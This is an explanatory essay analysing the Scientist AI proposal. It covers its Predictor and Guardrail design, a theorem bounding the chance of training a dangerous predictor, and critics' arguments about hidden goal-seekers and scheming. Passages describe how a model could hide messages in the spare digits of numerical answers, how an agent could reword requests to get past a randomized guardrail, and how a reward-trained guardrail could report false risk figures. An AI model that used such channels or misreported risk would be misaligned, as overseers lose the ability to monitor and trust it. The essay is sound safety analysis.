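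The developers would break the rule if they then kept whichever version did best in a live forecasting contest, because published forecasts might influence the results. There would be a subtler problem if a training session covered many questions in a row and let the forecaster write notes for itself. Training would then reward a note for what it made possible later, which is a small step toward rewarding plans. Even the simple version doesn't guarantee an honest network, because performance on old questions cannot reveal whether a forecaster would steer new events.

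A system built on a stateless model can still have a memory if it keeps notes. Suppose a program saves each of the Predictor's answers and adds them to the next query. The Predictor still meets the 2026 definition, since its answer depends only on the current query, but the combined system has a memory. Chatbots commonly work this way, with software sending the earlier conversation to the model with each new message.

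In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described this kind of feedback as the way to turn Scientist AI into an agent, and said they wanted to avoid it. They also worried that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and suggested leaving out any reference to the AI. Numerical answers can also carry messages. If an answer has 16 binary digits and the first 7 give the probability to within about 1 percent, the other 9 could hold a message. Rounding would remove most of that space, but the Explainer's sentences would leave far more room for messages.

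Without any history, a guardrail would fail to detect that ten chemistry questions, each harmless on its own, together amount to a recipe for a weapon. The 2026 paper therefore allows the Guardrail's context to include past queries. A record that people can inspect is less worrying than messages a network writes to itself, but the Predictor takes both as input. Once the design includes history, its protection against hidden plans has to come mainly from training that never rewarded the network for leaving a message.

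### Whether the line is too sharp

Raymond D's broader objection was that the 2025 paper draws "an overly sharp distinction between agentic and non-agentic systems", and that its contrasts with reinforcement learning break down in highly capable systems. A powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world would probably also generate hypotheses about itself. Something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever its model of the world failed to match reality. The system might also be able to choose among several world models that all fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and people might not be able to tell that it was choosing.

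The paper describes agency as a matter of degree, so the charge is unfair to its definitions. The charge fits the paper's conclusions better, because they state that the design "eliminates goal-directedness", which does not allow for degrees.

One respondent attributed the paper's arguments to Bengio rather than themselves, and defended the approach on other grounds. They argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, the tighter the feedback between the system and the world, and the more of the world that lies between the model and the outcome. At one extreme is a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's stock price. Reinforcement learning for current language models is far less extreme, because the tasks are shorter and the feedback between the model and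 the world is looser. At the other extreme, training scores only the outputs themselves and ignores their effects.

The respondent thought a competent system at the top of the spectrum would almost certainly be a powerful agent, and one at the bottom was much less likely to be. There were exceptions, such as a network at the bottom that learns by copying a system from the top, and nobody could rule out an agent emerging by accident. Still, the respondent saw no reason to judge the risk to be about the same across the spectrum.

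Raymond D agreed that agency is a spectrum and that the paper's proposals push away from it, but expected them to fail against superhuman capabilities. A system that predicts agents over long periods will learn how agents achieve their goals. A model that predicts deceivers might also draw an analogy to itself and start to deceive.

Greater capability weakens some of the protections. A more capable Predictor could infer more about its situation from a single query, so the lack of memory would matter less, and it could do more damage with one well-chosen number. The ban on rewarding influence does not weaken with capability, because it is part of the training program. The network can still learn how deception works, but training never rewards deception for its effects. The theorem on dangerous Predictors is meant to address whether that knowledge could still turn into a goal in the trained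 network.

Consequence-invariance does not fully answer the objection about several world models. Shuffles don't change the past, and the 2026 paper counts the candidate causal models as part of the past, so no shuffle can detect a Predictor that favours one of two equally well-supported theories. The posterior target covers this case because it requires equal weight on both theories, and the loss penalizes a network that picks one. The protection against hidden steering here comes from averaging over the theories, not from the absence of a reward for outcomes.

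Another commenter noted that if training without rewards for outcomes needs more computing power to reach a given ability, such as finding a cure for cancer, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency that the method was meant to avoid. The commenter suspected that the net effect might depend on which ability developers need, and was unsure whether anyone could work it out without experiments. The commenter gave the extreme example of drawing a network's settings at random until one set had a low loss. This procedure never pushes a network toward any outcome, but the commenter did not think people would consider it safer.

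## The 2026 bound on dangerous predictors and the assumptions it rests on

The central theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that would do serious harm even behind the Guardrail. It compares trained Predictors with a baseline of networks that have randomly drawn settings and about the same loss.

### Harm and the Guardrail rule

The designers have to choose a harmful event, $H$, and describe it in ordinary language. Two of the paper's examples are that the system reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, and that it concentrates economic, computing or political resources in a single actor beyond a set limit. The paper describes the choice of $H$ as very difficult and does not try to settle it. The theorem applies to whichever event the designers choose and does not cover harms they leave out.

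The Guardrail measures risk in log-odds, which for a probability $p$ are:

$$\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The risk of releasing an answer $q$ in a context $c$ is the resulting increase in the log-odds of harm, as the Predictor $Q$ estimates it:

$$\Delta = \Big[\operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\text{release } q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\text{withhold})\big)\Big]_+$$

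The plus sign turns negative values into zero. The threshold for withholding an answer is $\alpha$.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance of success, and the Guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1 percent (an invented figure), releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 6.1, and any sensible threshold would block it.

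Log-odds make the rule sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that doubles a risk from one in a million to two in a million adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. Raising a risk from 50 to 50.1 percent adds only 0.004, although the increase in probability is a thousand times larger.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and each of a thousand answers adds 0.009. Each answer is within the limit, but if the increases add together, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 8,100. A one-in-a-million risk becomes 0.8 percent. A separate limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, therefore applies to the risk from the whole deployment.

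### Dangerous Predictors and loss bands

Let $\gamma_Q$ stand for everything the system releases when the Guardrail runs on the Predictor $Q$. The *residual risk* of $Q$ is the amount by which these releases raise the log-odds of $H$, compared with never answering at all:

$$a_H(Q) = \Big[\operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\gamma_Q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} P_n\big(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{withhold everything})\big)\Big]_+$$

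A Predictor is *dangerous* if $a_H(Q)$ is greater than $A_{\text{safe}}$. Both probabilities come from the posterior $P_n$, so a Predictor cannot pass as safe by underestimating the harm it does. But if the posterior is wrong about harm, the classification is wrong too. A Predictor whose releases raise the risk too far counts as dangerous whether it has a hidden goal or has merely misunderstood something.

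An earlier version of the argument compared dangerous Predictors with all possible Predictors. Bengio (2025) illustrated it with the game of Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If only one move in a hundred is good, and winning takes about a hundred good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. Predictors that reliably steer people toward a difficult goal should be similarly rare, so Bengio thought training was very unlikely to produce one by chance.

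That reasoning proves too much, because accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them. The 2026 paper deals with this by comparing Predictors that are about equally good. It sorts all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, so that those in the same band $B$ have nearly the same training loss. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of Predictors before training, $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ steps, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of dangerous Predictors. Then $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest dangerous fraction in any band before training:

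$$R_{\text{shell}} = \sup_B \nu_0(\mathcal{A} \mid B)$$

The other quantity, $C_{\text{bad}}$, is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step and in every band that training reaches, it must satisfy:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal{A} \mid B)$$

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that at every step of training, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of the two:

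$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

To prove it, split the dangerous Predictors by band. Within each band, training has multiplied the dangerous fraction by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, and that fraction was at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ to begin with:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

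The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to one. Suppose that $10^{-12}$ of the Predictors in a high-loss band and $10^{-13}$ of those in a low-loss band are dangerous before training, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000. Training moves Predictors from the high band to the low one, but at most $10^{-9}$ of the total can be dangerous, however training distributes them.

The theorem follows by algebra once the limit on enrichment is assumed. It formally requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite. This is easy to satisfy, because a computer can represent only finitely many Predictors and no fraction can exceed 1, so some finite constant always works as long as training reaches only Predictors that were possible at the start. But the safety case needs a small constant. With the same $R_{\text{shell}}$ of $10^{-12}$ and a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of $10^{12}$, the bound is 1,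 which every probability satisfies.

Nobody can compute either quantity directly. Designers cannot improve the bound by lowering $A_{\text{safe}}$, because more Predictors usually count as dangerous under a stricter limit, which can raise $R_{\text{shell}}$.

### The property behind each premise

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Harm takes many coordinated errors, which are rare among Predictors with the same loss |
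| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Training contains no signal about the outcomes of released answers |
| $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$ | The posterior, given a neutral prior and good data, estimates harm well enough for the Guardrail to contain it |

The proof does not use the condition on the posterior, but the safety case needs it. If a Guardrail running on the exact posterior let too much harm through, Predictors close to the posterior would generally do the same. Most Predictors in the lowest-loss band would then be dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be near 1. The condition is a separate assumption because a limit on each answer does not guarantee a limit on the total. The paper suggests dividing an overall risk budget among the answers but leaves the details to future work.

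The only random draws in the proof are of whole Predictors, so the proof does not assume that theories are drawn from the posterior. Averaging over theories is relevant to the condition $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$ because it affects the probability of harm under the posterior.

Consequence-invariance, the rule that training never favours a Predictor for the effects of its answers, does not appear in the proof either. It is part of the paper's argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small.

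### How rare coordinated errors are

The authors illustrate the rarity argument with a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Here $H$ is severe mental harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. They expect such harm to take a long period of gradual influence, during which the Guardrail wrongly passes one reply after another. To give a sense of scale, they take 100 critical replies for each of 100 users and suppose that one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 of them would be:

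$$(10^{-2})^{10^4} = 10^{-20000}$$

The paper adds that the figure of one in a hundred is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction with the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are related.

However, the number is so small because the 10,000 judgements are assumed to be independent. A single network makes them all, so one fault can affect every one. For example, the Guardrail queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if a reply is sent and if it isn't. A Predictor that ignored the "if" clause would give the same probability both times, so the Guardrail would calculate an increase of zero and pass every reply. If one in 10,000 Predictors in a band had this fault, and the chatbot's unchecked replies were enough to cause $H$, the dangerous fraction would be about $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-20000}$.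 With a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000, the bound would then allow training to raise that fraction to 10 percent.

The design partly protects against such faults by requiring training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, so that misreading them raises the loss. If these questions make up 1 percent of the training mix and the misreading adds an average of 0.05 to the loss on each, it adds 0.0005 to the total, so no Predictor with this fault can have a loss below 0.0005. Predictors with higher losses can still have the fault, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the worst fraction in any band, including bands that training passes through early.

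The paper also notes that networks can start out with probabilities near 0.5, far above the low harm estimates needed for false reassurance. This helps if the Guardrail checks a single estimate. But the paper's rule compares two estimates, and a network that gives 0.5 for both also shows no increase.

The rarity argument is weaker for harms that require fewer errors. If one wrong answer could cause the harm, one in a hundred predictors would be dangerous, by the paper's illustrative figure. The paper restricts the argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

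### The refinement in Appendix B

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a more detailed bound for each band:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le \exp\big[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\big]$$

The last term, $d_B\Psi_B$, measures how rare any one harmful pattern of errors is. Here $d_B$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ. The other terms offset this rarity. $N_H(B)$ is the number of harmful patterns, $K_B^{\mu}$ measures how strongly random initialization is already biased toward them, and $K_B(t)$ measures how much training could add to that bias by accident.

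In the paper's simplest case, a Predictor's errors are modeled as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space with $d_B$ dimensions. Only $m_H$ of them matter for the harm, and a Predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large share of its error lies along those dimensions. Suppose there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter, so the average share is 1 percent. If danger requires a share of 2 percent, the paper's formula limits the dangerous fraction to about $10^{-850}$.

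If Predictors can differ in only 1,000 independent ways, of which 10 matter, the average share is still 1 percent and the dangerous share still 2 percent, but the same formula gives a limit of 0.14. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many errors are independent.

The 2026 paper takes $d_B$ to be close to the number of possible questions, which is astronomically large, though it allows for a smaller value. A real network has far fewer adjustable settings than there are possible questions, so its answers cannot all vary independently. Networks can answer new questions only because what they learn from one question carries over to others, and mistakes carry over in the same way. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions where Predictors can vary widely without much change in loss.

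### How much training could raise the fraction

A factor of $10^{12}$ corresponds to only about 40 bits of information. Each bit can halve the set of Predictors under consideration, so 40 bits can single out a subset that makes up $10^{-12}$ of a band. A $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000 corresponds to about 10 bits. If the dangerous fraction were $10^{-850}$, training would need about 2,800 bits to find it. A tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$ thus leaves more room for a large $C_{\text{bad}}$.

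Training on outcomes deliberately supplies this kind of information. Programs trained by reward beat strong opponents at Go, although a random player's chance of winning is $10^{-200}$ in Bengio's example, because training uses wins and losses to adjust the program towards better play. If a Predictor's training contained a similar signal about harm, rarity alone would give no protection, so this part of the argument depends on the ban on rewarding outcomes.

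Training can also concentrate on rare behaviour without rewarding outcomes. A network trained only to predict expert moves in Go will learn to suggest good moves, because experts usually play them. The paper's reply is that accuracy works against the rare behaviour here, since a dangerous Predictor has to be wrong about harm. This is a good reason to expect fewer dangerous Predictors as the loss falls, but it helps less within a band, where every Predictor has about the same total error. The loss doesn't distinguish a Predictor whose errors are harmless from one whose errors all hide the same danger.

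Other features of training might distinguish dangerous Predictors from the rest, such as the size of the gradients (the signals that adjust the network) or the shape of the loss around a particular Predictor. The paper accepts that these features could correlate with danger, but argues that any correlation would be accidental and limited because nothing in training labels a Predictor as dangerous. That is plausible, but it's an expectation about real networks that doesn't follow from consequence-invariance.

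The theorem supports comparing a trained network only with random networks that have the same loss. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network could not do except by incredible luck. That claim is too broad, because training is supposed to give a network abilities that a random one lacks, such as forecasting the weather.

The theorem also shows why fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee, as Bengio acknowledged in the interview. The starting distribution would consist of one capable model and slight variations on it. If that model had a hidden goal that made it dangerous, the dangerous fraction could be close to 1 before fine-tuning began.

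In the same interview, Bengio listed adding noise to training among the conditions that help secure the guarantee. The July paper makes a more cautious claim, that noise may keep training from concentrating on dangerous Predictors but that its effect on $C_{\text{bad}}$ still needs study.

### The limit result and the scaling claim

Readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small can fall back on a simpler result in Appendix A, which makes no assumption about it. As training continues and the Predictor $Q_t$ approaches the posterior, its residual risk approaches the posterior's:

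$$\lim_{t \to \infty} a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$$

This requires a Guardrail running on the posterior to keep the risk within its limit. The Predictor must also become accurate, and the few questions it still gets wrong must not matter for $H$.

The limit result is relevant to the claim that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wanted a design whose risk of loss of control would fall as its capabilities grew. They argued that with ordinary agents this risk rises, because the better a system optimizes an imperfect measure of what people want, the further it departs from their wishes. A Predictor that gets closer to a safe posterior as computing power grows should avoid this problem.

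However, a limit describes only where training ends up. Suppose $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5. An untrained Predictor might have a residual risk of 0, because its answers are useless to everyone. After some training, it might predict chemistry well but predict poorly how people misuse chemistry, so the Guardrail would let dangerous answers through. Its residual risk might then be 3. With more training, it would get better at predicting misuse too, and the risk might fall to 0.1. This sequence is consistent with the limit result, even though more computing power made the system more dangerous for part of the training.

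Training could pass through dangerous Predictors, and the main theorem is meant to cover this stage. But the theorem gives the same bound at every step, so it does not show that the danger falls as training continues. Together, the results support a weaker form of the scaling claim, that the risk from imperfect approximation should disappear with enough computing power if the assumptions hold. They do not show that each increase in computing power makes the system safer. More computing power cannot reduce the risk that remains with the exact posterior, though better data or a stricter Guardrail might.

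When LawZero announced the theorem, it concluded that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, with no trade-off. That holds for accuracy about harm, but in the example, learning chemistry made the Predictor more accurate overall and also more dangerous, because it had not yet learned enough about misuse.

### Could the best predictor contain a goal-seeker?

Critics of question-answering AI have argued that training for accuracy alone could produce a system with goals, even if it learns only from fixed data. A powerful predictor has to make many internal choices, such as which inputs to attend to, which calculation to do next and when to stop. Training shapes these choices to improve accuracy. Once the system can recognise other ways to improve accuracy, such as taking over more computers or making the world easier to predict, it might use those too.

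Such a system could have a perfect training record. Early on, it would not know how to misbehave, and later it would understand that misbehaving during training would lead to correction. Researchers call a goal-seeking process of this kind an *inner optimizer*. This argument does not assume any reward for outcomes, so banning such rewards doesn't answer it.

One reply to the critics is that training changes a network in small steps. A network that had only partly learned to seek a goal would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over and give up accuracy for influence. Training would then weaken whatever had caused the error. It is also easier for a network to learn not to plan at all than to learn to plan and hide it. Finally, a perfect training record is compatible with any later behaviour, including crashing or displaying an irrelevant picture, so the critics need a reason to expect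 goal-seeking in particular.

Their reason is that solving very hard problems favours general methods, and pursuing a goal by any available means is about as general as a method can be. They also doubt that the half-formed stage would be detectable, since a system too weak to deceive anyone might also be too weak to try. The disagreement is over whether a system would start trying to influence the world before it could hide the attempt well.

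The 2026 paper does not need to settle this. According to the paper, a hidden process can cause $H$ only through coordinated errors about harm, and the theorem treats those errors the same way whatever their origin. These errors also raise the loss, because they are departures from the posterior.

The penalty could be very small, since a goal-seeker that gave false answers to one training question in a billion and was accurate on the rest would add almost nothing to its loss. It could therefore be in a very low band, and the argument would then depend on how rare such Predictors are in that band. The critics are in effect claiming that they are not rare. If containing a goal-seeker is one of the easiest ways for a network to become very accurate, a large share of very accurate random networks will contain one, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ will be large. A calculation that treats errors as arrows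 in random directions cannot settle this, because it leaves out how networks produce their answers.

The critics' argument is also incomplete. A good Predictor has to model planning in order to predict people, so finding something like a planner inside it would not be enough to show that it is dangerous. The planner would also have to control the Predictor's own answers about harm. A network's generality can explain why it models planning, but doesn't show that the planner would control those answers.

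In its explanation of the design, LawZero says that the training "does not produce a schemer". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which supports only the conclusion that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if the product of $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. LawZero was more careful in its announcement, where it called the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

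### What the proposed test could show

The paper proposes looking for evidence against the theorem's premises by training many Predictors from independent random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Researchers would concentrate on the loss bands where training usually ends. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band would count against a small $R_{\text{shell}}$. Among trained Predictors, the cause could also be a large $C_{\text{bad}}$, but either way the product would be too large for the bound to be reassuring.

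Finding no dangerous Predictors would be much less informative. If researchers trained 1,000 Predictors and a perfect test found no dangerous ones, they could be 95 percent confident only that the probability of training a dangerous one was below about 0.3 percent. Supporting a bound of $10^{-9}$ in the same way would take about three billion training runs.

Sampling untrained networks would not solve the problem, because almost none of them have a loss as low as a trained network's. The paper mentions methods from statistical physics that might explore the low-loss bands more efficiently, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that it keeps moving among networks instead of settling on one. The paper acknowledges that experiments like these can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but cannot certify it without a further argument for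 why they should be rare.

Researchers would also have to recognise a dangerous Predictor when they found one. The definition uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for the real world. Researchers could start with small artificial worlds, where a computer can list every theory and calculate the true effect of each release on $H$.

The paper proposes a separate check on $C_{\text{bad}}$, in which researchers would test whether gradients or other features visible to training predict which Predictors are dangerous among those with the same loss. If these features do, training has information that could lead it toward the dangerous Predictors.

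The assumption that errors are largely independent would be easier to test, because researchers would not need to find a fully dangerous Predictor. They could train a few hundred small networks and check whether those that underestimate harm on one question also underestimate it on others. If one mistake usually came with thousands of related ones, the dangerous fraction would be far larger than in the chatbot calculation.

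## What is lost if the system maximizes instead of sampling

The proof of the 2026 theorem does not involve drawing a theory from the posterior. If the system picked a maximum instead of sampling, what the safety case would lose depends on what the system maximizes. Training a Predictor is already a search for a maximum, because it looks for the network whose answers best fit the target, which is the average over all the theories.

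Instead of averaging, the system could maximize in four ways. It could use only its most probable theory, report only the most probable answer, give the answer that will score best for accuracy after release, or give the answer that will earn the highest reward for its results. The first two lose information about the evidence because they discard less probable theories or answers. The last two choose an answer for its consequences, so its purpose becomes bringing about a result instead of reporting what is probably true.

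### Using only the most probable theory

In the running example, theories A, B and C have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give harm probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the guardrail blocks every action whose estimated probability of harm is above 5 percent, which is a simpler rule than the one in the actual design.

| What the guardrail uses | Estimated harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all three theories | 0.12 | Block |
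| The most probable theory | 0 | Allow |
| One theory drawn at random | 0, 0.1 or 0.9 | Allow 60 percent of the time |

A single random draw at least blocks the action sometimes, but an agent could exploit the randomness. If the guardrail drew a new theory each time, an agent that submitted the action three times would have about a 94 percent chance of getting it through. The 2025 design gives identical queries identical answers, so repeating the same request wouldn't work, but the agent could still reword it.

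A system that maximizes loses caution, and Bengio and colleagues made this objection themselves in 2025, when they criticized systems that "over-confidently and arbitrarily" use one explanation when another fits the data equally well. The estimate of 0 is miscalibrated, because if the posterior is calibrated, about 12 percent of actions like this one will do harm, and the system will have reported no risk for any of them. The estimate is not strategic, though, since the effects of reporting it played no part in the choice of theory A.

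Using a single theory does not give training a reason to favour one future over another. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues said that some non-Bayesian methods are probably consequence-invariant too, and their own proof can be adapted to show that this one is. Let $\hat W$ be the causal model with the highest posterior. A Predictor that uses only this model answers:

$$M(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, \hat W, D_n)$$

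Now apply a shuffle $\sigma$, which swaps possible futures while preserving the past and every prior probability. The dataset and the causal models both count as part of the past, so:

$$M(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = P_0(\sigma y \mid \sigma x, \hat W, D_n) = P_0(y \mid x, \hat W, D_n) = M(y \mid x)$$

The theorem's algebra also still holds if developers train toward $M$. They can sort Predictors by loss and multiply the largest dangerous fraction in any band by the limit on how much training can raise that fraction. But the bound would be worthless if a Guardrail running on $M$ let through too much harm, just as it would be with an unsafe posterior. In the example, a Guardrail could plausibly keep harm within its limit by using the average, but not by using theory A.

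Picking one theory can also magnify small errors. Suppose that one theory has a posterior of 0.51 and predicts no harm, while its only rival has a posterior of 0.49 and gives harm a probability of 0.9. The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.44. If the network wrongly shifts two percentage points of weight to the rival, the average rises only to 0.46, but the estimate from the most probable theory jumps from 0 to 0.9. If the rival were instead the slightly more probable theory, an equally small error could hide a large risk by dropping the estimate from 0.9 to 0. If the two theories tied exactly, the training target would no longer be unique.

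More computing power would not restore the caution, because a perfect search would return theory A every time and the estimate would stay at 0. More data might help if new observations counted against A and in favour of C.

### Reporting only the most probable answer

A system could average over every theory correctly and then discard the uncertainty by reporting only the most likely answer. If asked whether the action will do harm, it would answer no, because the probability of harm, 0.12, is less than one half.

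In the earlier Guardrail example of a deadly toxin, releasing the answer raised the probability of harm from 0.1 to 30 percent. A system that reported only the most probable answer would output "no harm" in both cases, so the Guardrail would detect no increase and release the answer. Changing the threshold would not help, because the Guardrail would miss any increase that left the probability of harm below 50 percent.

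When a question has more than two possible answers, a maximizing system's answer also depends on how the possibilities are grouped. Suppose a chemical has a 40 percent chance of being harmless and a 20 percent chance each of damaging the liver, the kidneys or the nerves. Given those four options, the system would answer "harmless", although the chance of some damage is 60 percent. Given only "harmless" and "harmful", it would answer "harmful".

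A system can give a short answer without losing this much caution. The 2026 paper describes a "confidence classifier", which returns "true" when the Predictor's probability is close to 1, "false" when it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With cut-offs at 0.05 and 0.95, it returns "unknown" for the action's probability of 0.12, and a guardrail can block the action on that basis.

A system that gives the most probable answer normally passes the test of consequence-invariance too, because that answer depends only on the posterior. The exception is a tie. If the system has to name one side of a fair coin, it must favour an outcome that the evidence doesn't favour, and Bengio and colleagues defined having a goal as breaking this kind of symmetry. The choice has no effect on the coin, but if the system has to name the winner of an evenly balanced election, its answer might decide the result,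 even if it broke the tie at random.

### Choosing answers for their results

Maximizing a forecast's accuracy after release is harmless when the forecast cannot change the outcome. Nobody's forecast affects an eclipse, so the forecast with the best expected score is the posterior probability. In the bank run, however, announcing that a run was certain gave the best expected score, even though the actual probability after that announcement was 0.946. A forecaster could find that answer by averaging perfectly over every theory of how depositors behave, and better averaging would only make the manipulation more reliable.

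In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that selecting Predictors or outputs by their error after release would create pressure to steer the world. They added that a large $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be "unsurprising" if training could optimize for consequences directly. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction. The theorem would still hold, but there would no longer be much reason to expect a small bound.

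A reward for results can separate the answer from the estimate altogether. Suppose a company trains its guardrail on profit, and an approved action earns 1 unit, a harmful one costs 5, and a blocked one earns nothing. At a harm probability of 0.12, approving the action is worth:

$$1 - 5 \times 0.12 = 0.4$$

The company allows any action with a reported risk of 5 percent or less, so 0.05, 0.01 and 0 all earn the highest reward, and the honest answer of 0.12 earns nothing. The system needs a good estimate of the risk to work out which report earns the most, so it could average over A, B and C perfectly and still report a false number. If harm reduced the reward by 10 units instead of 5, approval would yield −0.2 on average, and the system would report something above 5 percent. The decision would be right, but the number would not be an estimate of the risk, because 0.06 and 0.99 would earn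 the same reward.

More computing power tends to make this worse, as it does with the ordinary agents discussed earlier. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story they call apocryphal, about a factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was a number of nails and huge, useless ones when its quota was a weight. Some failures, such as taking over the mechanism that gives out rewards, may appear only when a system has enough computing power to discover them.

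The table below applies the five safety claims to each replacement. "Stated" marks a verdict that the authors give or that their definitions directly imply. For example, their definition of honesty requires that an answer be chosen without regard to the value of its effects. "Inferred" marks a conclusion from the examples and arguments above.

| Replacement | Honesty | Caution | No hidden goals | No steering | Safer with more computing power |
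|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable theory | Not strategic, but miscalibrated (inferred) | Lost (stated) | No new incentive, but the bound may be worthless (inferred) | Unaffected (inferred) | Lost (inferred) |
| Most probable answer | Not strategic, but omits the uncertainty (inferred) | Lost, unless the system can answer "unknown" (inferred) | No new incentive, but the bound may be worthless (inferred) | Unaffected except in ties (inferred) | Lost (inferred) |
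| Best score after release | Lost where answers affect outcomes (stated) | Lost where a confident answer can make itself come true (inferred) | Main support lost (stated) | Lost (stated) | Risk may grow (inferred) |
| Highest reward for results | Lost (stated) | Depends on the reward (inferred) | Main support lost (stated) | Lost (stated) | Risk grows (stated) |

### Sampling in proportion to reward

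Bengio and colleagues compare the Bayesian approach to "reward matching", which looks for all the ways of earning a high reward instead of settling on one. The comparison works for caution, but sampling can still be unsafe if the reward favours a harmful answer. Suppose a system can give 999 harmless answers, each with a reward of 1, and one manipulative answer with a reward of 1,000. If it draws answers in proportion to reward, it will choose the manipulative one with probability 1,000/1,999, or about half the time. Over ten such questions, it will almost certainly manipulate somebody at least once. Bengio and colleagues warned of a related danger in 2025, that sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization".

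### Searching for the most alarming theory

Maximization can also make a guardrail safer. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.001 predicts that an action will cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of $n$ random draws finds this theory is:

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The guardrail would need about 4,600 independent draws for a 99 percent chance of sampling an alarming theory whose probability is 0.1 percent, and it might have to repeat them for every action. A search for the most alarming plausible theory could find that theory directly.

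Bengio, Cohen and colleagues developed this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), the year before the Scientist AI proposal. They imagine a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member's theory is correct. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others may outweigh the correct member. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the result cannot be lower than the correct member's estimate. Real theories are not equally plausible, so a search has to weigh each theory's estimate of harm against the probability that the theory is correct.

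### A bound for independent observations

The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes independent observations of a process that doesn't change. It also assumes that the theories can be listed, that each predicts something different, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Write $h(T)$ for the probability of harm according to theory $T$. The guardrail uses the "cautious" theory $\tilde T$, which has the highest product of posterior and harm:

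$$\tilde T = \arg\max_T \; P(T \mid D)\,h(T)$$

For theories A, B and C, the products are 0, 0.03 and 0.09. The guardrail therefore picks C, estimates the harm at 0.9 and blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, the cautious theory's estimate is always at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the true theory $T^*$ eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on:

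$$P(T^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde T) \;\ge\; P(\tilde T \mid D)\,h(\tilde T) \;\ge\; P(T^* \mid D)\,h(T^*)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the right-hand one because the cautious theory has the highest product. Dividing both ends by $P(T^* \mid D)$ gives the result.

Nobody knows how many observations this takes. Once the guarantee applies, the most probable theory is also the true one, so a guardrail that used only that theory would get the harm exactly right. The search for a cautious theory is useful mainly before that point. The right-hand inequality holds from the start, and it can be rearranged:

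$$h(\tilde T) \;\ge\; h(T^*) \, \frac{P(T^* \mid D)}{P(\tilde T \mid D)}$$

If the cautious theory is three times as probable as the true one, its estimate is still at least a third of the true probability of harm. The most probable theory's estimate has no such lower bound. For example, if C is true, the estimate from A, the most probable theory, is 0 when the correct figure is 0.9.

The cautious theory can still miss a rare disaster. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.001 and predicts harm with certainty, while another has a posterior of 0.999 and gives harm a probability of 0.01. Multiplying each posterior by the theory's probability of harm gives 0.001 and about 0.01, so the guardrail picks the second theory and estimates the probability of harm at 1 percent.

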